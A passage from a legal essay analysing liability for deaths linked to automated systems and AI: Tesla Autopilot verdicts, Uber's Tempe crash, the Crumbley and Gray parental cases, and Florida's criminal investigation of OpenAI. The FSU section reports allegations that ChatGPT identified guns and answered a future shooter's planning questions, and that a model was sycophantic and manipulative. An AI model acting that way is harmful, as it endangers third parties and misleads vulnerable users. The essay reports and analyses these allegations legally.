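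In Florida, a jury can award punitive damages against a car manufacturer only if the company showed a "reckless disregard for human life equivalent to manslaughter" in designing and marketing the vehicle. The evidence must also be clear and convincing, a higher standard than in most civil cases but lower than proof beyond a reasonable doubt. Florida's Fourth District Court of Appeal had applied the same test earlier in 2025, in *Tesla v. Banner*, where it required negligence "the same as that required to sustain a conviction for manslaughter" (quoted by the law firm Maderal Byrne, 2025).

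The jurors in *Benavides v. Tesla* therefore came close to deciding that a company had committed manslaughter by selling an automated system with too few limits. But they may not have found criminal recklessness, because the Florida statute allows punitive damages for gross negligence, which it defines as "conscious disregard or indifference" to other people's lives. A company can be indifferent to a danger that nobody there has thought about. The judges in *Banner* likewise considered what Tesla "knew, or reasonably should have known", which is the civil version of recklessness.

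Florida's law is unsettled even on the civil standard. The judges in *Banner* refused to allow punitive damages over another fatal Autopilot crash because the system was "state-of-the-art" and met every industry and regulatory standard. Bloom answered that the *Banner* court had ruled at an earlier stage, with less evidence. She had evidence that Tesla knew of the danger and could have fixed it, and that other manufacturers had avoided it. Her distinction seems sound, because a manufacturer that meets every standard can still be reckless if it knows of a lethal flaw the standards do not cover.

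Tesla asked for a new trial or a smaller award, arguing that the jury should not have heard about Elon Musk's public statements or about other accidents it considered too different. Musk, its chief executive, had said in 2017 that Tesla owners would be able to sleep in their moving cars in about two years. Bloom rejected the request in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) still listed the case as pending there in July 2026.

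Part of Tesla's appeal concerns the cap on punitive damages, which Florida generally sets at three times the compensation. In the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), several business groups argue that the cap should be three times Tesla's own share, or $127.7 million. Bloom used the full compensation, which puts the cap at $387 million. If Tesla wins only on this point, the award would shrink but the finding of reckless disregard would stand. If the appeals court follows *Banner*, it would overturn that finding as well.

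Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) makes the simpler objection that the jury should not have punished Tesla after finding McGee mainly responsible. But the jury's percentages measure only responsibility for the crash, not what each party knew. A company with a third of the responsibility can have behaved worse than its share suggests.

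### Why the drivers were the ones prosecuted

Criminal law allows a prosecutor to charge both the driver and the company, because two defendants can both cause the same death. Neither can escape liability by showing that the other was more to blame. The prosecutors who charged Vasquez and Riad could in principle have charged Uber and Tesla as well.

Prosecutors had a much easier case against the drivers. Uber's camera had filmed Vasquez looking down, and the streaming company's records showed that a programme was playing on her phone. Riad had run a red light at 74 miles an hour. Each driver had made the fatal mistake, and an existing offence covered it. Prosecuting either company would have required engineers to explain the software and documents to show what managers knew, and a conviction would have brought only a fine.

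Benavides Leon's family had different incentives. They sued in April 2021, and their lawyers spent four years obtaining documents and questioning experts, with the prospect of a very large award. They also had less to prove, because a manufacturer is liable for a defective design even if it took care and nobody there had a guilty state of mind. The jury had to consider Tesla's attitude to human life only when deciding punitive damages.

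Companies put a person in the driver's seat to catch the software's mistakes, so when the software kills someone, that person has usually failed too. Prosecutors will tend to charge that person, even if the company knew that people are bad at this job. Britain has already legislated to protect the person in the seat from some of these charges. If a car has no driver, prosecutors will have to consider charging the company or charge no one.

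### Do programmers control what the car does?

Software like Uber's learns to recognise objects from examples, and the people who build it cannot predict every mistake. No programmer at Uber wrote an instruction to classify Elaine Herzberg as a vehicle. The NTSB accepted that a system still in development will make errors. On this view, a programmer has no more control over the car than a driving instructor has over a former pupil.

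The comparison fails for Tempe, because engineers had chosen the rules that made the mistake fatal. Under those rules, the software discarded its record of Herzberg's movements whenever it reclassified her, waited a second before emergency braking, and did not brake hard if that would only soften a collision. Uber changed all three rules after the crash. When it simulated the crash with newer software, the car recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. Uber ran that test itself, and other parts of the software had also improved, so the new rules may not fully explain the result, but the engineers plainly had the power to change the outcome.

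That does not make each programmer guilty. The engineer who wrote the one-second pause may have assumed that two alert people would be in the car, and whoever removed the second operator from the cars may never have heard of the pause. As at Boeing, the danger came from the combination of decisions, and a manager who approved the tests while knowing about both would be a more suitable defendant than either of them.

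Tesla had less control over the last moments in Key Largo. McGee was pressing the accelerator, and the parties agreed that in the final five seconds he was better placed than Tesla to avoid the crash. The family's own experts conceded that he might have reached for his phone and crashed without Autopilot, as other drivers had at the same junction. That concession would make it much harder for a prosecutor to prove causation in fact. Tesla's control came earlier, when it decided which roads Autopilot would work on and how easily a driver could turn it on again after a strikeout.

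### The lives-saved defence

In 2018, 36,560 people died on American roads, and human error contributed to most of those deaths, according to NTSB testimony to the Senate. A manufacturer can argue that its system will kill some people but save many more. The business groups supporting Tesla add that punishing a company for one imperfect safety feature will lead other companies to leave such features out.

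This argument is serious because, unlike Malone, a company that prevents a thousand deaths and causes ten has a very good reason for taking the risk.

But the total number of lives saved doesn't justify every decision the company makes. Suppose that human drivers would kill 100 people a year on certain roads, that automated cars would kill 40, and that a cheap limit on where the system operates would reduce that to 10. Selling the cars without the limit still saves 60 lives a year, but a prosecutor would ask about the 30 deaths the limit would have prevented. Benavides Leon's family made much the same argument. They said that Tesla should have restricted Autopilot, monitored drivers by camera and made the car brake for obstacles outside its lane, not that it should have withdrawn the system.

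The business groups reply that safeguards have drawbacks too. A car that brakes for everything near the road will sometimes brake when there is no hazard, and the car behind may hit it. That is a fair point about braking, but a much weaker excuse for letting drivers use Autopilot on roads where Tesla, in its own manual, told them not to.

The company also needs good evidence that its system saves lives. Benavides Leon's family accused Tesla of publishing a safety report that misrepresented how often Autopilot users crashed compared with other drivers. A fair comparison has to use crash rates from similar roads, since Autopilot is meant for highways, where crashes are rarer per mile.

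Uber could not have offered such evidence in 2018. Its cars had driven the 11.2-mile Tempe loop about 50,000 times, or some 560,000 miles, while Americans drive very roughly 90 million miles for each road death. Even a perfect record on that loop would have shown almost nothing about whether the cars were safer than human drivers. Uber's better argument is that it had to test on real roads to build a safer car. But when it resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car, left Volvo's emergency braking on and drove no faster than 25 miles an hour. The research could evidently continue without the risks Uber had taken in Tempe.

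## People v. Crumbley: answering for a killing that someone else chose

Malone pulled the trigger himself, but if an AI system helps a user plan a shooting, the developer can argue that the user's decision caused the deaths. Courts usually accept this argument, because another person's later, deliberate crime normally breaks the chain of causation between an earlier wrong and a death. In 2024, however, Michigan juries convicted James and Jennifer Crumbley of involuntary manslaughter for four murders their son committed.

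### The gun and the school meeting

Ethan Crumbley was fifteen. In March 2021 he texted his mother that a demon was throwing bowls around the house. She was out riding horses with his father and did not reply. He later told a friend that he had asked his parents for medical help, and that his father had given him some pills and told him to "suck it up".

On 26 November James bought a nine-millimetre handgun, with Ethan beside him in the shop. Jennifer took Ethan to a shooting range the next day and described the gun online as "his new X-mas present". Two days later a teacher caught Ethan looking at ammunition on his phone in class. Jennifer texted him, "LOL. I'm not mad. You have to learn not to get caught."

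On the morning of 30 November another teacher found a worksheet on which Ethan had drawn a handgun and a body with bullet holes. He had also written "Blood everywhere" and "The thoughts won't stop Help me". The school counsellor, Shawn Hopkins, called the parents in and urged them to take him to a doctor or therapist that day. Jennifer said they had to go back to work. Neither parent mentioned the new gun, and nobody looked in Ethan's backpack, where he was carrying it.

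The meeting lasted about fifteen minutes. Roughly two hours later, Ethan killed Madisyn Baldwin, Tate Myre, Hana St. Juliana and Justin Schilling, and wounded seven others. After the school announced that there was a shooter, Jennifer texted him, "Don't do it."

### Why the son's decision did not break the chain

Prosecutors accused the parents of gross negligence, both in leaving the gun where Ethan could get it and in failing in their duty as parents to control him. The parents replied that under Michigan precedent a third party's intentional crime always breaks the chain of causation.

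A unanimous three-judge panel of the state's Court of Appeals disagreed. Murray (2023), in *People v Crumbley*, explained that a deliberate crime normally breaks the chain of causation because a reasonable person would not have anticipated it. That reason no longer holds when a reasonable person would have anticipated the crime. The parents knew about the hallucinations, the gun and the drawing, so a jury could find that the shooting was foreseeable.

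Murray even doubted that Ethan's crime was a separate, intervening act. He contrasted it with an 1878 case in which a man knocked another man down and a horse then killed the victim. The attacker had no connection with the horse, whereas the Crumbleys had supplied the gun, left their son's illness untreated and declined to take him home. An AI system that answers a killer's questions while he plans is also more closely connected with him than the attacker was with the horse, although its developer did not raise the killer or buy his gun.

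The parents argued that nobody could foresee their own child committing a mass shooting. Murray answered that the more important question was whether the parents could foresee Ethan shooting someone that day. By the same reasoning, a prosecutor would not need to show that an AI company could have predicted a user's target or the number of victims.

Foreseeability settled only causation, and the jury still had to find gross negligence. Prosecutors did not charge the parents with murder, so *Crumbley* offers no guidance on malice.

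Murray also limited the ruling, writing that deliberate crimes still generally break the chain of causation, that his decision depended on these "uniquely troubling facts", and that he was deciding only whether there was enough evidence for a trial. Riordan (2023), in *People v Crumbley*, agreed but added that the law does not punish poor parenting, even when a troubled child has access to a gun. He wrote that the result "easily may have been different" without the drawing, which showed that Ethan was thinking about shooting another person.

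The Michigan Supreme Court declined to hear the parents' appeal in October 2023, as White (2023) reported. The parents had separate trials, and each received ten to fifteen years in prison. In June 2025 the trial judge refused them new trials, although prosecutors had not disclosed agreements with two former school employees, according to Court TV's *Judge upholds James and Jennifer Crumbley's convictions*.

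Jennifer has since asked the Court of Appeals to acquit her. According to CBS News' *Jennifer Crumbley asks appeals court to throw out her involuntary manslaughter convictions*, she argues that she had no legal duty to prevent her son's intentional crimes. Her lawyer also objects that prosecutors charged Ethan as an adult while accusing her of failing to control a child. The court does not appear to have ruled yet. Until it does, the main authority is the 2023 decision, which concerned only whether the evidence justified a trial.

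### The murder conviction of Colin Gray

Colin Gray gave his son Colt a rifle for Christmas. On 4 September 2024 Colt, then fourteen, used it to kill two students and two teachers at Apalachee High School in Winder, Georgia. In March 2026 a jury took less than two hours to find Colin Gray guilty of two counts of second-degree murder, two of involuntary manslaughter, and multiple counts of reckless conduct and cruelty to children (GPB, 2026).

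Colt pleaded guilty in July 2026 and received life without parole. The same week, a judge ordered his father to serve fifteen years in prison, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Father who gave gun to Georgia high school shooter sentenced* (2026).

Gray's jury could convict him of murder without finding the malice that Malone's jury found. Georgia defines second-degree murder as causing a death while committing second-degree cruelty to children, with or without malice. The cruelty offence requires criminal negligence, which Georgia's code defines as wilful, wanton or reckless disregard for other people's safety. Because the murder charge depends on cruelty to children, the jury convicted Gray of murder for the two students and of manslaughter for the two teachers. According to Newsday, second-degree murder carries a sentence of ten to thirty years, and involuntary manslaughter one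 to ten.

Pennsylvania has no equivalent kind of murder. Gray's conviction is more relevant to causation, because his jury also held him responsible for deaths that his son chose to cause. But a jury's verdict does not bind other courts.

### Pennsylvania's stricter rule and its decline

In *Commonwealth v. Root*, the drag-racing case that Max Feinberg later cited, the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania refused to define causation as broadly as civil courts do. It reversed Root's manslaughter conviction because his rival had chosen to pull out into the path of a truck (Jones, 1961). Civil courts had broadened proximate cause so that more injured people could win compensation, and Jones thought it "too harsh to be just" to imprison people on the same basis. He required a "more direct causal connection" for a homicide conviction.

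Jones gave the example of a shopkeeper who illegally sold a cartridge to a boy under sixteen. The boy later got hold of a gun and injured someone, and a civil court held that the sale was a proximate cause. Jones wrote that if criminal courts used the same test and the victim had died, the shopkeeper would have been guilty of involuntary manslaughter, a result he plainly thought absurd.

An AI developer would cite this example because a chatbot's instructions, like a cartridge, do no harm until somebody decides to use them. But nothing in the example suggests that the shopkeeper knew what the boy would do, whereas Feinberg knew what his customers would do, and the same court upheld his convictions eight years after *Root*.

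Jones also noted that murder and manslaughter differ in the killer's state of mind, not in causation. A user's crime that breaks the causal chain therefore protects the developer from both charges.

Pennsylvania later adopted section 303 of its Crimes Code, which excludes liability for deaths that are too remote or accidental. In *Commonwealth v. Rementer*, Beck (1991) turned the section into a two-part test. Charles Rementer had repeatedly beaten his girlfriend, Mary Berry, in and around her taxi. She ran to a passing car for help, and the frightened driver pushed her away and drove over her without realising it. Beck first considered whether Berry would have died without the assault, and then whether her death was so remote from it that convicting Rementer would be unfair. Beck upheld his conviction for third-degree murder because a victim's attempt to escape is entirely predictable.

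| Pennsylvania case | What came between the defendant's conduct and the death | Conviction |
|---|---|---|
| *Root* (1961) | The victim steered into the path of a truck | Reversed |
| *Skufca* (1974) | Fire broke out after a mother had locked her children in | Upheld |
| *Howard* (1979) | A mother's boyfriend beat her child over several weeks | Upheld |
| *Colvin* (1985) | A woman collapsed on hearing that a stone had hit her house | Reversed |
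| *Rementer* (1991) | The victim fled and a driver ran her over | Upheld |

Beck still described the criminal test as stricter than the civil one, but she admitted that the extra word "direct" gave little guidance. In a separate opinion in *Commonwealth v. Spotti*, a judge of the Superior Court of Pennsylvania (2014) wrote that section 303 had "heralded the erosion" of the distinction between civil and criminal causation, and that *Rementer* was the first case to show its effect. That seems right. *Root* is still good law in name, but courts now apply its strictness mostly by considering whether a conviction would be fair.

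Beck's test remains in use. Lane (2026), in *Commonwealth v. Garcia Arce*, upheld the manslaughter conviction of a man who attacked his husband in their car, dragged him out beside a motorway and kept screaming at him. The husband ran into traffic. Lane held that the husband's flight was foreseeable.

Most of these cases involved accidents or frightened victims. *Howard* is closest to *Crumbley*, because the boyfriend's violence was deliberate and the mother was still criminally responsible for failing to protect her child. But a mother's duty to protect her own child is much clearer than any duty to protect her child's classmates.

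A Pennsylvania court would probably let a case like the Crumbleys' go to a jury on causation. Recklessness could be harder to prove, since prosecutors would have to show that the parents were aware of the danger that Ethan would shoot someone. Hopkins thought Ethan might be suicidal, and Jennifer may have thought the same. After the meeting she told a friend that he "can't be left alone", which could reflect a fear of either suicide or a shooting.

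Legislators could give more protection to people whose conduct precedes someone else's crime. For intentional and knowing crimes, the Hawaii Revised Statutes exclude results that are "too dependent on another's volitional conduct". Pennsylvania's section 303 does not contain those words.

### One child and millions of users

Unlike a parent with a child, a company has no general legal duty to control its adult customers. The lack of a duty would matter less if prosecutors relied on what the company did, as the Crumbleys' prosecutors did when they accused the couple of leaving the gun within reach. In Florida's criminal investigation of OpenAI over the Florida State University shooting, for example, a charge based on ChatGPT's answers would avoid some of the difficulty of proving that OpenAI had a duty to call the police.

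The parents also had only one child to watch. Suppose an AI company has 500 million users, fifty of whom will kill someone this year. Its software flags 90 per cent of those fifty, but it also flags one harmless user in ten thousand. It would flag 45 future killers and about 50,000 people who were writing thrillers or venting. Fewer than one flagged user in a thousand would be dangerous. These figures are invented, but any search for something so rare has this problem. An automatic flag is therefore much weaker evidence than the drawing the Crumbleys saw.

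The evidence changes when an employee at an AI company reads the conversation. She might still know too little, because she may read violent messages without knowing whether the user owns a weapon. Hopkins saw the drawing but did not know that the parents had just bought Ethan a gun, and Riordan thought his not knowing justified the prosecutors' decision not to charge him.

But she might also know more than the Crumbleys did. Ethan kept a journal that referred to his plan for a school shooting on each of its 21 written pages. His parents knew about the journal, but there was no evidence that they had read it. A user who describes such a plan to a chatbot leaves a similar record on the company's servers, and an employee who reads it has a more explicit warning than the Crumbleys got from the worksheet. The lawsuits over the Tumbler Ridge shooting in Canada also raise the issue of what OpenAI's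 staff knew about a user.

The Crumbleys could easily have prevented the shooting. They could have searched the backpack, taken Ethan home or used the gun lock, which police found in its original packaging. An AI company can close an account in seconds, but it cannot take away a user's gun. It could warn the police, who might not act. Murray found causation in fact because the murders would not have happened "that day" if the parents had removed Ethan from school. A prosecutor would struggle to prove that closing an account would have had the same effect if the user already had a gun and a plan.

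The school had many children in its care, so its position was in some ways closer to a company's. In 2024 the Michigan Court of Appeals rejected a civil suit against it, stressing that Ethan had "made the definite and premeditated decision" to attack, as Michigan Public reported. The ruling can be reconciled with *Crumbley* because the school had governmental immunity. Under Michigan's immunity law, only the single most direct cause of an injury counts, while under its criminal law a death can have several causes. A private AI company would not have that immunity.

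### Does the reasoning have a stopping point?

The Crumbleys' lawyers warned that the case would put parents across Michigan at risk of prosecution for their children's crimes, according to Law & Crime. The same worry applies to companies, because almost any earlier warning looks significant after a killing, and a company with millions of stored conversations will usually have one. Murray quoted a legal scholar's remark that courts and juries "select" the proximate cause of a harm rather than discover it.

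Murray's limits only partly answer this objection. Calling the facts unique does not show later courts which of them mattered. Preserving the general rule does little, because the exception applies whenever a jury finds the crime foreseeable. Riordan's opinion gives a clearer boundary because it relies on the defendants' specific evidence that this person might shoot someone and their knowledge that he had access to a gun.

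The same court, the Michigan Court of Appeals, limited this reasoning in *People v Aiyash* (2024). A petrol-station clerk remotely locked the doors on a man who threatened to kill him and tried to leave with some snacks. Three customers were also trapped inside, and they begged the clerk to let the man go. The clerk taunted the man for several minutes from behind bulletproof glass, then unlocked the door. The man shot all three customers, killing Gregory Kelly. The clerk had not known that the man was armed, according to Quimbee's *People v. Aiyash*. The court held that the shooting was not reasonably foreseeable and that the clerk was not guilty of manslaughter. It distinguished the Crumbleys, who had known about their son's condition and given him access to a gun, according to Komorn Law's *Charged with Involuntary Manslaughter for "Stopping" Thief*.

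*Aiyash* suggests that a company would not be guilty of manslaughter merely because it handled an angry customer badly. But an employee might still be prosecuted, since two lower courts let the charge against the clerk go forward before the Court of Appeals stopped it.

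## The Florida State University shooting and the criminal investigation of OpenAI

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI in April 2026 over the shooting at Florida State University for which Phoenix Ikner faces trial. He did so although there is no public evidence that anyone at the company read Ikner's conversations with its chatbot, ChatGPT, before the shooting. James and Jennifer Crumbley, by contrast, saw their son's drawing a few hours before he attacked his school.

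### The shooting and the chat logs

Shortly before noon on 17 April 2025, a gunman opened fire at the student union on the university's Tallahassee campus. He killed Tiru Chabba, who worked for a catering company, and Robert Morales, the campus dining director. Michigan Public's *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT over FSU shooting* reports five wounded, while Schneider (2026), in *Florida launches criminal probe into OpenAI to see if ChatGPT is responsible*, reports six. Police shot and arrested Ikner, a student at the university and the stepson of a sheriff's deputy. He denies two charges of first-degree murder and several of attempted murder, according to PBS's *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting*. Prosecutors intend to seek the death penalty, and his trial was due to begin on 19 October 2026.

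More than 200 AI messages are in evidence in Ikner's case. Much of the public detail about them comes from one side's account, the *Complaint* (2026) that Chabba's widow, Vandana Joshi, filed in federal court in May. It alleges that Ikner used ChatGPT for months. He got help with homework and described loneliness and depression, and ChatGPT advised him to see a therapist. According to the complaint, he also asked about extremist politics, earlier school shootings and the publicity such attacks attract. He uploaded photographs of guns, and ChatGPT identified them and explained how they worked. He asked when the student union was busiest. On the day of the shooting, he asked how the country would react to an attack at the university and what would happen to the shooter.

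Joshi argues that the conversations, taken together, would have led "any thinking human" to conclude that Ikner was planning to hurt people. She also alleges that ChatGPT never flagged the conversations for a person to review. If she is right, OpenAI's safeguards were poor, but a homicide charge becomes harder to prove because employees who never saw the conversations cannot have consciously ignored them.

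### What Florida is investigating

Uthmeier announced the investigation on 21 April 2026, after prosecutors reviewed the logs. "If ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing charges for murder," he said in *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* (Florida Attorney General's Office, 2026). OpenAI's spokesperson, Kate Waters, said the company was not responsible. She said ChatGPT had given factual answers widely available from public sources and had not encouraged anything illegal. OpenAI also contacted the police after the shooting to share information about the suspect's account.

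State prosecutors subpoenaed OpenAI's policies and internal training materials on users who threaten to harm others or themselves, and on reporting crimes to the police. They asked for every version in force between March 2024 and April 2026. They also demanded a list of the employees working on ChatGPT, and charts naming OpenAI's executives and senior managers on three dates, including the day of the shooting.

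These documents should show who was responsible for dealing with dangerous users and what rules those people were supposed to follow, but they are less likely to show what those people knew. The published list does not include internal emails, safety test results or reports about earlier users who had planned violence. Prosecutors would need such evidence to prove recklessness, and they may have asked for it since.

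At his press conference, Uthmeier promised to find out "who knew what, designed what, or should have done what". Those words cover negligence as well as recklessness. He added that people should be held accountable if they knew that such tragedies "might take place" and put profit first. But almost anyone who runs a service with hundreds of millions of users knows that some of them might commit murder.

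In June 2026, Florida Attorney General James Uthmeier sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, for deceptive trade practices. The Florida Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026) described the criminal investigation as ongoing. In late September, Uthmeier asked the court in the civil case to halt OpenAI's development of new models. WFSU News' *Florida's Attorney General wants to stop OpenAI development* (2026) still referred only to "possible criminal charges". As of early December 2026, Florida does not appear to have charged OpenAI or anyone who works there.

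### Helping a criminal on purpose

Uthmeier has publicly treated ChatGPT as an accomplice. Under section 777.011 of the Florida Statutes, anyone who aids, abets or counsels a crime is a principal, as guilty as the person who carries it out. On that basis, he said in Law360's *Fla. Probes OpenAI Over Alleged ChatGPT FSU Shooting Role* (2026), a human in ChatGPT's place would be charged as a principal in first-degree murder.

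The statute does not specify a state of mind for accomplices, but Florida's courts require one. Under the state's standard jury instruction, the defendant must have had a "conscious intent that the criminal act be done" and must have meant his words or actions to help.

Without this requirement, ordinary businesses would risk prosecution for their customers' crimes. A locksmith who teaches classes knows that an occasional student will turn to burglary, and a phone company knows that drug dealers make calls. In *Who's guilty when AI helps kill?*, Sheppard (2026) cites *People v. Lauria*, a 1967 California case about a man who ran a telephone answering service and knew that some of his customers were prostitutes. The court held that Lauria was not criminally responsible, because he charged them the same as everyone else and had no stake in their crimes. Sheppard, who teaches criminal law and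 has defended a mass shooter, concludes that AI developers would have the same defence, even if an occasional tragedy is foreseeable.

*Lauria* is less helpful to developers than that suggests, because the judges added that an answering service might be guilty on knowledge alone if its operator positively knew that a customer was using it for something as serious as collecting a ransom. A developer whose staff had read a user's plan for a massacre could not be confident that having no stake in the crime would protect it. But positive knowledge means knowledge of a particular customer's crime, and nobody has shown that OpenAI's staff knew of Ikner's.

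The prosecutions of Backpage and FedEx help to distinguish a general service from deliberate assistance. According to the indictment, Backpage edited advertisements, capped the number of reports it sent to a national centre for missing and exploited children, and expanded into the market for sex advertising when its competitor Craigslist left. Prosecutors accused FedEx of continuing to ship for illegal pharmacies after learning that some of their owners had been convicted. But the judge, Charles Breyer, reportedly doubted that prosecutors could prove FedEx had intended the drugs to reach people illegally. Before the government dropped the case, he also asked to hear from two federal drug agents who dealt with FedEx regularly and had never told it to stop.

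Just Security draws three tests from the comparison, which can also be applied to ChatGPT.

| Test | Backpage | FedEx | ChatGPT and Ikner |
|---|---|---|---|
| How detailed was the help? | Staff edited individual advertisements | Standard delivery | Individual answers, generated automatically |
| Did it mainly benefit criminals? | Yes | No | No |
| Did the company build its business around crime? | Yes, according to prosecutors | No | No evidence of this |

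ChatGPT resembles Backpage only in how detailed its help was. If an employee had written those answers for Ikner, the detail would be some evidence that the employee wanted him to succeed. But ChatGPT writes detailed answers for everyone, and nobody at OpenAI decided to write these for him. Joshi alleges that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to keep people talking, which would suggest a commercial reason to keep Ikner as a user but not a reason to want anyone dead.

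The US Supreme Court dealt with a similar problem in *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023). Relatives of a man killed in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Facebook and Google, whose platforms the group had used to recruit and raise money. The companies' software had recommended the group's videos to people likely to watch them. The Court unanimously rejected the claim because the software treated all content alike, and aiding a crime requires "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation" in it. A criminal court is unlikely to apply a lower standard than the Court did in this civil case.

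### If ChatGPT were a person

If a librarian had answered all of Ikner's questions over several months, among hundreds of other enquiries, without suspecting anything, she would have committed no crime. If she had begun to suspect an attack and kept answering because she did not care, she might be guilty of manslaughter. She would be guilty of first-degree murder as an accomplice only if she had wanted the killings to happen. Uthmeier's comparison therefore supports a murder charge only if he assumes that the imaginary person wanted them to happen.

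ChatGPT has no such intention for a prosecutor to prove, and Florida law does not recognise it as a person, so the defendant would have to be OpenAI or someone who works there. Even a case against the company would depend on some employee's state of mind.

Courts might eventually treat an AI system itself like an employee. Just Security discusses this possibility and cites a 2024 case in which a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for wrong fare information that its website chatbot had given a customer. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was a separate entity. But the customer only had to prove that the airline was negligent. Even if a court treated ChatGPT's answers to Ikner as OpenAI's own acts, a homicide prosecutor would still have to prove that a person had a guilty state of mind.

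Sheppard would change the law so that prosecutors could rely on the "functional equivalent" of a guilty mind when a chatbot's answers plainly assist a highly foreseeable crime. She admits it is unclear whom a court would then punish. If courts punished the developer, a company could be convicted even though nobody in it had done anything blameworthy. *Malone* does not support that result, because Malone himself was blameworthy.

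### The homicide charge Florida has not announced

A charge modelled on *Malone* would not require proof that anyone at OpenAI wanted Ikner to succeed. It would accuse the company, or one of its managers, of recklessly killing Chabba and Morales. Two Florida offences might fit, and a minor one could cover the survivors' injuries.

| Florida offence | State of mind | Maximum sentence |
|---|---|---|
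| First-degree murder, as an accomplice | Conscious intent that the murder happen | Death |
| Second-degree murder | A depraved mind, with ill will, hatred, spite or evil intent | Life imprisonment |
| Manslaughter by culpable negligence | Gross and flagrant disregard for human life | 15 years |
| Culpable negligence causing injury | The same, but nobody needs to die | 1 year |

Second-degree murder in Florida covers acts that are "imminently dangerous to another" and show a depraved mind, even if the killer did not plan anyone's death. It resembles the crime for which Pennsylvania convicted Malone, except that Florida juries must also find that the defendant acted from ill will, hatred, spite or an evil intent. Malone had nothing against his victim, so he might have escaped a murder conviction in Florida. A charge of depraved-mind murder against OpenAI would almost certainly fail, because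 a jury is very unlikely to find that a product manager there hated two victims he had never heard of.

Manslaughter by culpable negligence is a more realistic charge. Florida's standard jury instruction describes conduct that the defendant "must have known, or reasonably should have known" was likely to cause death or great bodily harm. "Reasonably should have known" describes negligence, so on paper Florida's standard is easier for prosecutors to meet than Pennsylvania's, which requires that the defendant was aware of the risk. But the Florida instruction also requires negligence so gross that it shows reckless disregard for life, and a jury would probably want evidence that somebody knew of the risk.

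Joshi's lawsuit may test much the same question. She accuses OpenAI of gross negligence and seeks punitive damages. After the Tesla cases, a punitive award against OpenAI would probably encourage prosecutors, although it would not prove manslaughter.

### Testing the charge against the facts

The charge requires a human act, and ChatGPT's replies to Ikner are not one. Prosecutors would have to base the charge on an earlier decision, such as releasing a particular model or running the service without sending worrying conversations to a human reviewer. OpenAI would call the lack of review an omission and deny any duty to act. Prosecutors could reply that operating ChatGPT every day was itself an act, just as Knoller's crime was taking a dangerous dog out rather than failing to buy a muzzle.

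There is little evidence so far that OpenAI was aware of the risk. Joshi alleges that the company received internal warnings in 2024 that GPT-4o, the model it was about to release, was sycophantic and manipulative. She also cites criticism that it had cut safety testing from months to days. If true, these allegations show that OpenAI rushed the release, but a tendency to flatter lonely people is a different danger from helping someone plan a shooting.

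Some of her evidence also concerns releases that came too late to have much bearing on the shooting. She quotes OpenAI's admission that, before it launched an update to GPT-4o, expert testers thought the model felt "slightly off", but that launch was on 25 April 2025, eight days after the shooting. She also relies on complaints from METR, an organisation that tests AI models, that it had too little time to examine OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. Those models came out the day before the shooting and can have played little part in conversations that lasted for months.

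Prosecutors would have much better evidence if they had a report from before April 2025 that other users had planned attacks with ChatGPT's help, along with a proposal to fix the problem and a manager's refusal. Uthmeier's civil complaint accuses OpenAI of suppressing internal safety warnings, so his office may already have evidence like this, but it has not shown that those warnings concerned violence against third parties.

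The case is also weak on probability, because hardly anyone who asks a chatbot about guns or the Columbine massacre goes on to kill. Prosecutors could add up the risk across all ChatGPT users and argue that somebody would eventually die. Essentially the same argument worked against Feinberg, but he had a small group of customers and knew what they would do. A jury may struggle to call a death "likely" when the defense can point to hundreds of millions of harmless users.

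As with Tesla's Autopilot, those users are a better reason for releasing ChatGPT than for leaving out a particular safeguard. Joshi says several safeguards were feasible, including software that links a user's conversations over time to detect a pattern, and human moderators who could decide whether to call the police. Ikner's questions may have looked harmless one at a time, so linking his conversations might have made a difference. But this safeguard would also have meant compiling a record of every user's worrying remarks, and a jury would have to decide whether OpenAI was grossly careless or was respecting users' privacy.

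Causation in fact is doubtful for some of the help and unproven for the rest. Waters's point about public sources matters because Ikner could have looked up most of the answers elsewhere. As a student at the university, he could see for himself when the student union was crowded. By Joshi's own account, the gun Ikner asked about just before the attack failed to fire, and he killed both men with another. Joshi has a better argument if ChatGPT's encouragement over several months helped turn a vague idea into a plan. That would be hard to prove beyond a reasonable doubt without testimony from Ikner, who has a strong reason to blame the chatbot.

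OpenAI would also argue that Ikner's decision to kill broke the chain of causation. Nobody has shown that OpenAI's staff had a warning about him as specific as the one the Crumbleys had about their son.

Finally, prosecutors have to identify the right defendant. In 1999 Florida charged a company, the maintenance firm SabreTech, with murder and manslaughter after oxygen generators it had prepared for shipping caused a fire on a ValuJet airliner, which crashed in the Everglades and killed 110 people. Prosecutors dropped those charges in 2001 when SabreTech pleaded no contest to mishandling hazardous waste, so no jury decided whether it was guilty of homicide. SabreTech's employees had handled the generators themselves, but the people at OpenAI who trained the model, wrote the rules for reviewing conversations and approved the release may have been in different departments, which is probably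 why Florida asked for the charts.

### The free-speech defence

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects much dangerous speech. In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the Supreme Court held that a state may not punish someone for advocating violence unless he intends to provoke imminent lawbreaking and is likely to succeed. Words that are part of a crime, such as an agreement to commit murder, are not protected.

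Two older cases about books are useful comparisons for ChatGPT. In 1991 a federal appeals court refused to hold a publisher liable to two mushroom pickers who needed liver transplants after relying on its encyclopaedia. The court reasoned that the information in a book is not a product and that the publisher had no duty to check it. In 1997 another appeals court allowed relatives of three murder victims to sue the publisher of *Hit Man*, a contract-killing manual that the murderer had followed. That publisher had conceded, for the purposes of the ruling, that it intended to help murderers.

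The *Hit Man* case creates a difficulty for the *Malone* approach. Proving that a company purposely helped a killer also does much to defeat the free-speech defence. If prosecutors charge only recklessness, they need not prove purpose, but they must then explain why the state may punish a company for supplying true information that it did not intend anyone to misuse.

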